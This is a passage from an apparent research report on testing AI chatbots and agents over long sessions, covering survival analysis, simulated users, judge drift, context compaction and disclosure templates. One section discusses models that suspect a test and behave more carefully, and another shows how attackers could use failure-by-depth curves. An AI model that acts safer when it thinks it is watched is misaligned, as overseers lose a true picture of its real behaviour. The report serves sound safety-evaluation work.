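- *PBT-Bench* (2026), a software testing benchmark, spent $2,288 in API fees on its main evaluation of eight models, in a study with 4,800 runs.
- One full pass of *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents attempt real AI research, can cost more than $300 in API fees and another $360 or so in computing time.
- A single pass of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026), which notes that dozens of passes are beyond many practitioners.

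*EarlyEval* saves money by predicting a run's outcome and stopping the run early. This is sensible for ranking agents by ability, but it would be poor for studying late misbehavior because the stopped runs never reach the late steps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studies running fewer tasks, which keeps the remaining runs at full length. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, sets a spending limit for each run and uses the same runs to calculate success at every lower limit. A safety tester could do the same with limits on steps or hours.

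Time can limit testing more than money does. Suppose a tester wants 384 runs of 30 hours each and can run 100 at once. The four batches would take 120 hours, or five days. Adding machines would reduce the number of batches but wouldn't shorten each run, so a tester with three days of access can't find out what an agent does on the fourth day.

### Conversations that end early

Some test conversations stop before the planned depth without any failure. The simulated user may decide that the matter is settled, or the software may crash. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, uses these conversations up to the point where they stop. Let d be the number of failures in a stretch of the conversation and n the number of conversations still running safely at its start. The estimated share that is still safe after several stretches is

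S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

This invented example starts with 100 conversations. For simplicity, those that stop without a failure do so at the end of a stretch.

| Replies | Safe at start | Failures | Stopped without failure | Safe through this stretch | Kaplan-Meier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 5 | 15 | 95% | 95.0% |
| 11–20 | 80 | 8 | 22 | 90% | 85.5% |
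| 21–30 | 50 | 5 | 25 | 90% | 77.0% |
| 31–40 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 80% | 61.6% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate avoids two mistakes in handling the 62 conversations that stopped early without failing. With 22 failures in 100 conversations, counting those 62 as safe gives a safe rate of 78%. This is too high because it treats a conversation that stopped at reply 10 as if it had safely reached reply 40. Leaving them out gives 16 safe conversations out of 38, or 42%, which is too low because it ignores the safe replies in the other 62.

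Estimates become less precise later in a conversation. The margin of error is about ±4 points after 10 replies and ±16 after 40, mostly because only 20 conversations entered the last stretch. A published curve should therefore give the number of conversations still running at each reply count.

The method also assumes that the conversations that stopped were no riskier than those that continued. If a safeguard closes a conversation because the user seems to be in danger, that assumption is wrong, and the curve will probably overestimate the model's safety.

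*SaFeR-Steer* reports Kaplan-Meier estimates of the chance that a model remains safe through turn 8. Multi-turn safety training raised the estimate from 6.0% to 67.7% for its 3-billion-parameter model and from 12.9% to 71.2% for its 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, about 18% of the smaller model's dialogues had no unsafe reply, three times the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Part of that difference probably comes from dialogues that ended before turn 8.

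Survival estimates depend heavily on how failure is defined, so readers need to know the failure threshold to interpret them. On *SaFeR-Steer*'s safety scale from −3 to 3, raising the threshold from 0 to 3 lowered the trained model's estimated ten-turn survival from 80% to 42%.

This kind of analysis is feasible at scale. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied it to 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps in a game based on the Stanford marshmallow test. At each step, an agent could take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one. The agents waited 16.5 steps on average, counting runs in which the agent never took the small reward as 20. A system card could put an average like this in its summary and the full curve in an appendix. The game is harmless and its decisions are simple, so grading it was much easier than grading conversations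 about self-harm would be.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

The low computing costs depend on a language model playing the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators gave all their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

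Using a better model doesn't reliably fix this, since Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models weren't always more realistic as simulated users. Their human participants were also playing assigned roles, and a distressed person late at night may behave quite differently from both the participants and the simulated users.

It is hard to predict how simulated users would bias a long safety test. A simulated user who gives up after two refusals would make the model's later replies look safer than they are. One told to attack for 100 exchanges may be more persistent than almost any real user, which would make the model look worse.

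A reviewer who checks 500 simulated conversations one at a time might find each one plausible and not notice that nobody in any of them gets angry, changes the subject or misunderstands. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole sets of conversations, using 1,000 real ones from 16 areas of use. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing. It suggests combining simulators with complementary behavior, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

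A developer could also have people repeat a small part of the test. At a minute per exchange, 40 conversations of 100 exchanges would take about 67 hours of participants' time. Forty conversations are too few for precise results at each depth, but they could reveal a large difference between real and simulated users. If the test covers self-harm, the participants would have to be trained actors or clinicians, because nobody should run it on people in crisis.

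### Whether judges can handle long transcripts

A judge that makes more mistakes on long transcripts can create a false trend. Suppose 1% of replies are unsafe throughout a conversation and the judge catches all of them, but it also wrongly flags 2% of safe replies early on and 10% late. The measured failure rate would rise from about 3% to about 11% even though the model's behavior hadn't changed.

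*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) provides some evidence that this can happen. In its tests, judges chose the better of two responses to a long text. Kev-4B, a small judging model, was right 78% of the time at 4,000 tokens but only about 58% at 8,000, while GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% throughout. The conversation in the earlier cost example would reach 8,000 tokens by the sixteenth exchange. The results at 64,000 tokens are weak, with only nine items for Kev-4B, and choosing the better response is a different task from labeling a reply unsafe. Still, using a small judge to save money could distort a depth curve.

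Length can also make conversations look better. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automatic judge scored simulated users higher on quality than a human reference set, 0.851 against 0.772. *ToolTurns* attributes part of that gap to longer dialogues, because the scoring rewards follow-up and sustained progress. The scores were almost equal on clarity and awareness of context, which depend less on length.

A tester can check a judge by inserting identical replies early and late in a transcript and seeing whether the grades change. The replies need to mean the same thing in both places, since "yes, go ahead" may be harmless at one point and dangerous at another. Human reviewers should also grade equal numbers of early and late replies, because a random sample of conversations will contain very few late replies if most conversations in the test end early.

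### Models that suspect a test

Longer tests give a model more chances to detect that the conversation is artificial. For example, a simulated user who never makes a typo or takes a break might reveal that it is a test.

A model that becomes more careful once it suspects a test would look safer late in the conversation than it is in real use. It could look less safe if it decides that the situation is fictional and nobody can be harmed. Testers can mark the first reply where the model's written reasoning mentions a test and compare conversations with and without such a mention, but this won't detect suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

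Starting a test from real conversations, as OpenAI did with its past coding tasks, makes it more realistic, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes suspected it was being tested. Most outside testers also have no access to real users' conversations, and a developer would need a good privacy policy before sharing them.

### What counts as one session

Context compaction makes depth ambiguous. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the software compacted an agent's history whenever it filled 90% of the context window. An agent might then be at step 300 of its task but only 20 steps past the last summary. If the agent forgets a restriction because the summary left it out, the number of steps since that summary may explain the failure better than the total, so a tester should record both.

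Products will also reach compaction after different numbers of exchanges. At 500 tokens an exchange, a model with a 32,000-token window would fill 90% of it at about exchange 58, while one with a million-token window would take 1,800 exchanges. A 100-exchange test would therefore include compaction for the first model but not the second.

Memory creates the opposite problem, because a new chat may already contain notes from earlier ones. A developer could test the same opening request with an empty memory and with notes from a long previous conversation, and report the two results separately.

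Safeguards in Anthropic's apps automatically send some flagged requests about cybersecurity or biology to less capable models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble this caused for outside testers of Claude Fable 5. In Claude Code, a different model answered flagged prompts, and testers had to search a separate log to find out when. Through the API, flagged prompts produced a refusal unless the tester had set up a fallback.

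When a long conversation is flagged, the tester can reasonably end the test, count the flag as a safe reply or let the substitute model continue. For users, the behavior of the whole product matters most, so the main result should include the substitute's replies. To study the original model, the tester should mark those replies separately and remember that the conversations that stay with the original model are probably less risky.

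### Which depths deserve testing

Most existing tests are short. *SaFeR-Steer*'s benchmark averages 6.3 turns, with a maximum of ten, and SafeMT, another multi-turn safety benchmark, averages four, with a maximum of eight. The students in Jain, Park and colleagues' study averaged 90 queries in two weeks, at roughly 380 tokens a query. Testing at about 100 exchanges is therefore reasonable for products that keep a long history, though 38 students can't represent all users.

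Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT is far beyond that range. Its million words are about 1.3 million tokens, or some 2,700 exchanges of 500 tokens. If the context window had no limit, rereading the conversation so far at every exchange would cost about $14,000 at Fable 5.2's uncached price and less than $400 with caching. A developer could afford a few such tests but would struggle to have anyone read hundreds of them. Testing the next 20 replies in real conversations of this length, used with permission, would be more practical.

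Developers have much better data on how long people talk, and they should choose which conversation depths to test by counting replies as well as conversations. Suppose 900 of 1,000 conversations last 5 exchanges, 90 last 40 and 10 last 300. The 10 longest make up 1% of the conversations but contain 27% of the replies. A developer that tested only up to the 99th percentile of conversation length would miss most of those replies.

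Testing at a single dialogue length can also mislead. *SaFeR-Steer* tested a 3-billion-parameter model on SafeMT before and after safety training. Before training, attacks succeeded 26% of the time in two-turn dialogues, 42% in four-turn ones and 34% in eight-turn ones. After training, the rates were lower but rose with length, from 6% to 17% to 21%. The worst results came at four turns before training and at eight turns after it, so a test using only four-turn dialogues would miss the trained model's worst result.

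Judging by the neuroscience runs, agents should probably be tested to at least 400 steps. The middle half of the Codex runs with the longer instructions took 260 to 420 steps, and the middle half of the Claude Code runs on the same tasks took 130 to 270. At step 180, a typical Claude Code run would be finished but a typical Codex run would be only about halfway through, so a tester comparing them should also report how much of the task each has completed.

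### Who could afford the tests

Large developers already have most of what they need to measure behavior by session length. They run multi-turn tests, know how long their users' sessions last, and pay for computing at cost instead of at list prices. Their main expense would be expert time, and the testing might also delay a release. They could limit both by testing long sessions only in areas where people have them, such as emotional support and agentic coding, and keeping shorter tests elsewhere.

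A smaller developer could start with 100 conversations of 50 exchanges in one risk area. At Fable 5.2's prices, running the tested model would cost about $110 with caching, and a 90% score would have a margin of error of ±6 points. Even with separate models to simulate the user and judge the responses, computing would cost a few hundred dollars. Hiring someone who can recognize bad advice about self-harm would cost more, but small companies could reduce that expense by sharing scenarios and human-graded examples.

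Outside testers face the tightest limits. If Trajectory Labs had used all its requests to Fable 5.1 on 100-exchange conversations, it would have had a margin of error of about ±7 points on a result near 90%, and no requests left for other attacks. Testers may also have only a few days, and they can't always tell when a safeguard or a summary has changed the conversation. Requiring them to report by session length would be unfair unless developers also gave them enough time and requests, and labeled every reply from a substitute model.

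## What publication would achieve and how it could mislead

Results by session length would be most useful to organizations that control how people use a model, such as a business that can cap session length or a regulator that sets the interval for break reminders. They would be a poor basis for ranking developers unless one tester ran the same simulated users against every model. The leading reporting templates give developers almost nowhere to put such results, although the essentials would fit on one page.

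### Who would act on the results

A business choosing a model needs to know how the model behaves in conversations as long as its customers will have. In *TAF-MED*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than a competitor on first replies, but of all the models tested it was the most likely to become unsafe later. A clinic whose chatbot answers one question per patient might reasonably accept it, while a clinic that allows follow-up questions should choose a different model. A single score for whole conversations would hide the difference between first replies and later ones.

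A business deciding whether to limit session length needs to know when failures happen. In the marshmallow game that Bogdanov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini's risk of taking the small reward stayed low apart from occasional late spikes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, most of the risk came in the first two or three simulated minutes, and for Llama 3.1 8B it rose early and again after minute 14. A 13-minute limit would prevent some of Llama's failures but hardly any of Gemini's. The same reasoning applies to more serious failures.

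A parent might allow quick homework questions but not a whole evening of conversation. A clinician whose patient talks to a chatbot every night might suggest starting a new chat each time. Starting a new chat helps only if the risk rises within a conversation and the product's memory feature doesn't carry the old conversation over.

Few parents or patients would study a curve, though. In *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten experts said that evaluation reports are used mostly by auditors. Policymakers lack the time and technical background to read them closely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) names hospitals, schools and public agencies among the institutions that can't see enough of a model's risks. A school's technology officer is a more realistic reader than a parent. A parent would need one plain sentence, such as "crisis advice became less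 reliable after about 50 messages."

Regulators could use a curve of failure rate by session length to choose the interval for break reminders. If failures rose steeply after an hour of typical use, a regulator could require a fresh conversation at that point instead of a reminder at three hours. Developers could also use each other's curves to decide where to focus training. A developer whose failure rate tripled over 100 exchanges while a competitor's stayed flat would know that late failures are probably avoidable.

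### Training to the test

Developers might train their models to do well at the session lengths reported in disclosures and neglect the rest. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own documentation scoring system, since a provider may chase points instead of being more open. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning from the car industry, where Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A chatbot company could similarly insert a hidden safety reminder just before the fiftieth exchange if testers always checked there.

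Developers could tune a model to behave well only at the conversation depths being tested, but this is fairly easy to prevent. Testers can report failures over ranges, such as exchanges 26 to 50, and choose some extra depths after the developer has finished the model. They should also run a few conversations past the longest published depth, in case behavior gets much worse there. If a developer responds by making the model safe at every depth, the test has worked.

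It is harder to stop a developer from training against the simulated user. A model trained on thousands of conversations with one simulated user may learn that user's habits without becoming safer with people. An outside tester could keep some simulated users private, but readers would then have to trust the tester's description of them.

### Comparisons between developers

Even simple tests give different results when different people run them. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice test because the testers used different software. Tests of long conversations leave much more room for such differences. In the mental health study by Cheng, Kang and colleagues, changing how the simulated patient behaved made the same models fail about twice as early.

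The hundred-message curves from Salmani and Lewis aren't suitable for ranking models either, and the researchers don't present them as a ranking. Each model also played the user in its own conversations, so Gemma's low scores might partly reflect that Gemma was more effective in the user role. The researchers withheld the prompts and conversation logs to limit misuse, so others can't repeat exactly the same test on another model.

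The choice of script can determine whether a curve rises or falls. Neergaard and colleagues found that Phi-4 became more accurate as sessions got longer under every script they tried, while Qwen2.5 became less accurate under a misleading one. A developer could make Qwen2.5 look stable by choosing a neutral script.

A developer can compare its new model with its old one if the simulated user and the grading stay the same. To compare developers, a single outside tester would have to run the same simulated users against every model. Until someone does that, each published curve should carry a warning against comparing it with another company's.

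### What attackers could learn

A published curve of failure rate by session length has some value to an attacker, who could use it to decide whether to continue a chat or start a new one. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each of the first 50 replies in a chat and a 2% chance on each later reply. An attacker who splits 100 messages evenly among ten new chats has about a 10% chance of causing at least one failure, while one who sends them all in a single chat has about a 65% chance.

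Attackers can also discover this by trying, and they can't learn what to write from a failure rate by depth. The information would save them some effort, mainly in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. For self-harm or emotional dependence, the user is usually the person in danger, so publishing the full curve gives attackers very little. Developers could therefore reasonably publish detailed results for some risks and withhold them for others.

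McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer with sensitive results leave the hazardous details out of its public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. That body then provides a statement for the public report. Under their standard, a developer that does this loses no credit for the omission.

For session length, the institute could receive the full curve and the transcripts. It might then state publicly that the failure rate per reply at exchange 100 was no more than twice the rate at the start. This would tell readers whether the model gets much worse without telling attackers the depth at which it does. A statement that the institute had received the results would be much less useful. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (*EvalCards*, 2025) call one version of this problem "compliance washing", where a company satisfies a rule by disclosing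 something incomplete or selectively positive.

Under confidential reporting, buyers see only a one-line summary, so they can't work out the risk at their own session lengths. It also depends on the institute having enough staff to read what it receives. Confidential reporting makes sense for weapons but works poorly for companion chatbots, because schools and clinicians need the details.

### A model's curve and a product's curve

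A curve for the bare model may exaggerate the risk in a finished product, particularly late in a conversation. Suppose a separate monitor has an independent 5% chance at each exchange of detecting a dangerous conversation and intervening. The chance that it has intervened is 40% by the tenth exchange and 92% by the fiftieth, so the product's failure rate could stay flat even as the model's rises.

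The reverse error can also occur when a business builds on the model without the developer's safeguards. For example, Anthropic's self-harm score with its own system prompt would mislead a business whose product lacked that prompt. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to name the safeguards that were active and ideally to give results with and without them. Guessing one result from the other is risky because, as they point out, OpenAI's o1 model scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them.

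### What existing templates ask for

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for reporting AI tests, but most don't cover session length. The audit card checklist includes how much time the auditors had, but not how long the tested sessions lasted. An EvalCard lists the languages and types of input tested, along with scores for abilities and safety. The sample card for the model OLMo 2 has a single safety score, 80.6, based on six datasets. A developer could mention session length in the card's free-text footnotes, but the card has no field for it.

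STREAM comes closer to requiring results by session length for agents. Its 28 criteria cover only benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, but they require some indication of the size of agent tasks and, for full credit, the limits on time or tokens. An agent with a ten-hour limit may finish in one hour, so reporting the limit doesn't show how results vary with duration.

*Every Eval Ever*, a shared format and public database that covers more than 22,000 models, has the best existing fields for recording session length. Contributors who submit records of individual test items must label each one as single-turn, multi-turn or agentic, and can add the number of turns or tool calls.

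| Template | Conversation length | Task duration |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards, Staufer and colleagues | No field | No field, only the auditors' own time |
| EvalCards, Dhar and colleagues | No field, but free-text footnotes | No field, but free-text footnotes |
| STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues | No field | Task size, and limits on time or tokens |
| AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues | No field | No field |
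| Every Eval Ever, Batzner and colleagues | Label for each item, optional number of turns | Optional running time and number of tool calls |

Optional fields often stay empty. In the *Every Eval Ever* database, about 99% of test runs are missing the name of the service that ran the model, largely because contributors copied the results from papers and leaderboards that had left it out. An optional turn count would probably be left blank most of the time too.

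The data often exist already. UK AISI's testing software records whether a limit on messages, time or tokens stopped a run, according to its *inspect ai.event* documentation. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that records tokens, context compactions and human input at each turn of a long agent run. The simplest reform would add one required line to an existing template. STREAM already has a criterion on results under alternative testing conditions, and short and long sessions could count as two such conditions.

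### A minimal disclosure

The following example uses a fictional consumer chatbot and invented numbers. It covers one risk, unsafe replies to users who mention suicidal thoughts.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of length | Exchanges |
| Longest session tested | 100 exchanges |
| Conversations tested | 400, each from a different scenario, none stopped early without a failure |
| User type | Simulated adult in distress who returns to the subject but doesn't try to trick the model |
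| Safeguards switched on | System prompt and crisis-line notice |
| Safeguards switched off | Human review of flagged chats |
| Memory | Empty at the start |
| Real use beyond the tested range | 1% of conversations, containing 6% of replies |

The results below include 95% intervals in parentheses. The last column shows where replies fall in real use, across conversations on all subjects.

| Exchanges | Safe at start | First failures | Per-turn failure rate | Cumulative failure rate | Share of real replies |
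|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 400 | 8 | 0.20% (0.09–0.40) | 2% (1–4) | 50% |
| 11–25 | 392 | 12 | 0.21% (0.11–0.36) | 5% (3–8) | 22% |
| 26–50 | 380 | 28 | 0.31% (0.20–0.44) | 12% (9–16) | 14% |
| 51–100 | 352 | 92 | 0.60% (0.49–0.74) | 35% (30–40) | 8% |

A conventional whole-conversation score for this chatbot would be 65%. The breakdown also shows that the risk per reply triples. If that risk had stayed at 0.20%, only 18% of conversations would have failed by exchange 100. The breakdown also suggests that capping conversation length would help. Someone who had two separate conversations of 50 exchanges would face a 23% chance of at least one failure, compared with 35% in one conversation of 100, provided that the new chat started afresh.

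The per-turn rate can be falsely reassuring on its own because it leaves out conversations that have already failed. Of the *TAF-MED* conversations that had been safe so far, 54% failed at the second message and about 17% (224 of 1,350) at the third. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that the danger had mostly passed, but more than half of all third replies were unsafe. If a model often keeps failing after its first mistake, its developer should also report the share of all replies that are unsafe at each turn.

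Finding out why the risk rises in the example would take a controlled comparison. For an agent, the table would measure session length in steps, and it should also give hours and the number of barriers the agent met.

### Stating only the tested range

A disclosure of a few sentences would take much less work: "With our standard safeguards on, we tested conversations of up to 10 exchanges with a simulated adult in distress. In real use, half of all replies come after the tenth exchange. We make no claim about longer conversations."

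Any developer that runs multi-turn tests could already publish the range of session lengths they cover, because doing so requires no new tests and gives attackers almost no useful information. A buyer could then see that the tests don't cover a product meant for hour-long conversations. The disclosure wouldn't help the buyer choose between two models tested over the same range or set a limit on session length.

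Publication could also reward developers for testing as little as possible, since a company that never tests long conversations has no bad results from them to report. Disclosures therefore need to state how much real use falls outside the tested range. A developer that had to report that half its replies fell outside that range would have some reason to test longer conversations.

Small developers could start with these sentences. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another proposed template, is also designed so that an evaluator can leave fields blank and still produce a useful record. The full breakdown makes more sense for large developers whose products people use for hours, in areas where a failure late in a session could do serious harm.

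### A precedent from medicine

Drug regulators faced a similar problem with medicines that people take for years. To address it, regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan agreed in the 1990s on a guideline called ICH E1. It applies to drugs that patients will take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page still lists the guideline as current.

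The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets three approximate numbers. About 1,500 people should have taken the drug in total, including those who took it briefly, although Japan accepted as few as 500. Usually 300 to 600 of them should have taken it for six months, and at least 100 for a year. The six-month group should be large enough to reveal whether common side effects "increase or decrease over time". A depth curve similarly shows how behavior changes over a session.

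The figure of 100 fits the same 3/n rule that applies to agent runs without failures. If none of the 100 patients has a serious side effect, the true one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%.

American and Japanese regulators required the one-year data before approval, while European regulators could accept them afterwards. The guideline also calls for more patients or longer trials when there is a specific reason to expect late harm, such as results in animals or problems with a related drug.

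AI testers could borrow the general design: many sessions of moderate length, fewer very long ones, and more long ones when a related model has failed late in a session. They would need different numbers. A 3% ceiling would be far too loose for a chatbot that holds a million long conversations with distressed people, since it would allow up to 30,000 failures. And 100 simulated conversations may be less informative than 100 real patients, because the simulations may all be unrealistic in the same ways.

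A drug stays chemically the same during a year-long trial, but Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after about two months. A computer can simulate 100 exchanges quickly, so it is practical to retest the model's side of a long conversation after each update. But to measure how six months of nightly conversations affect a person, researchers would have to follow real users for six months, as drug trials do, and by the end the product would probably be running on a different model.
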